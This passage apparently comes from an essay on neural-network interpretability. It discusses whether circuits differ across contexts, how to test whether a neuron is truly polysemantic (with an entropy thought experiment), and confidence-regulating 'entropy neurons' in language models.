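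The search for circuits can also produce differences between the circuits found in different contexts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares 75 circuits from five Pythia models, all for copying a token from earlier in the text, with tokens ranging from common to rare. The circuits looked different for common and rare tokens. But connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

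Bayat Makou and colleagues then checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that six of these transformers used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. The circuits consisted of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, so the results do not rule out differences between neurons inside a block.

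Other circuits do differ in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test each case by running each context's circuit on the other context and repeating the search within one context to see how much the circuits vary by chance.

A split based on a neuron's direct inputs avoids part of this problem. The terms of the neuron's weighted sum on a given image are fixed and can be read off without a search. On a cat image, N1's activation comes from the cat input, however many circuits can detect cats. Uncertainty arises when we also claim that the neuron belongs to *the* circuit for a task. Méloux and colleagues note that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the aim is only to predict or control the model. Someone who wants to switch off one role of a neuron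 needs a split that works on new inputs, even if other splits would work too.

### A property that nobody has named

Calling a neuron polysemantic requires judging that its concepts are unrelated. Barez and colleagues say that such concepts appear unrelated "from a human perspective", and that a concept need not have a natural description in human language.

Suppose a neuron activates on descriptions of a gas getting hotter and of two different gases mixing. Both processes increase entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements are consistent with a system's overall state. Someone who had never heard of entropy might call this a polysemantic neuron for temperature and mixing. Sorting the texts by upstream attribution would split one concept into two, as with the "found on land" reading of N1.

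The objection is too easy to make in general, because "temperature or mixing" is also a single property. So is "cat or car". A proposed property should therefore predict something that the list of known concepts does not. Entropy makes at least three such predictions:

- **A new case that should activate the neuron.** Melting ice gains entropy while its temperature stays the same and nothing mixes with it.
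- **A familiar case that should not.** Removing a wall between two samples of the same gas, at the same temperature and pressure, does not raise the entropy, although the samples mix.
- **A match in size.** Mixing half a mole each of two ideal gases raises the entropy as much as heating one mole of a gas such as helium from 300 to 476 kelvin at constant volume. The two should raise the neuron's activation by similar amounts.

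If the neuron only combined temperature with mixing, it should stay inactive for the ice and activate for the two samples of the same gas, and we would not expect the amounts to match. The first two tests are more realistic than the third because a model's estimate of entropy may be rough.

A researcher could get further evidence from the neuron's effects by inserting its activation from a text about heating into a text about mixing. If later layers treat the neuron as a measure of entropy, the model's answers about entropy should change in the same way in both texts. If the neuron has two separate meanings, later layers have to use other neurons to tell them apart, so the effect should depend on the surrounding text.

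These tests require somebody to think of the right property first. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that machines have concepts for which people have no words, and that researchers should invent words for them. They assume this rather than prove it, but they cite a study in which researchers extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. People can therefore learn at least some concepts they have no words for. They also warn that a familiar label can hide a difference. For example, a neuron labelled "sentiment" may not track what people mean by sentiment.

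Language models contain neurons whose role has little to do with any topic. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies "entropy neurons", named after the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction. These neurons are in the last layer and have large output weights, but they add almost nothing directly to the score of any particular token. They make the residual stream larger, and the final normalisation step divides by the stream's size, so all the logits shrink together. This makes the model less confident without changing its top choice. For example, if two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first gets 88 per cent of their combined probability. If both logits are halved, it gets 73 per cent.

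To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once letting the divisor change and once holding it fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in models from several other families. The evidence came from the neurons' weights and effects, so no one had to find a common topic in the texts that activate them.
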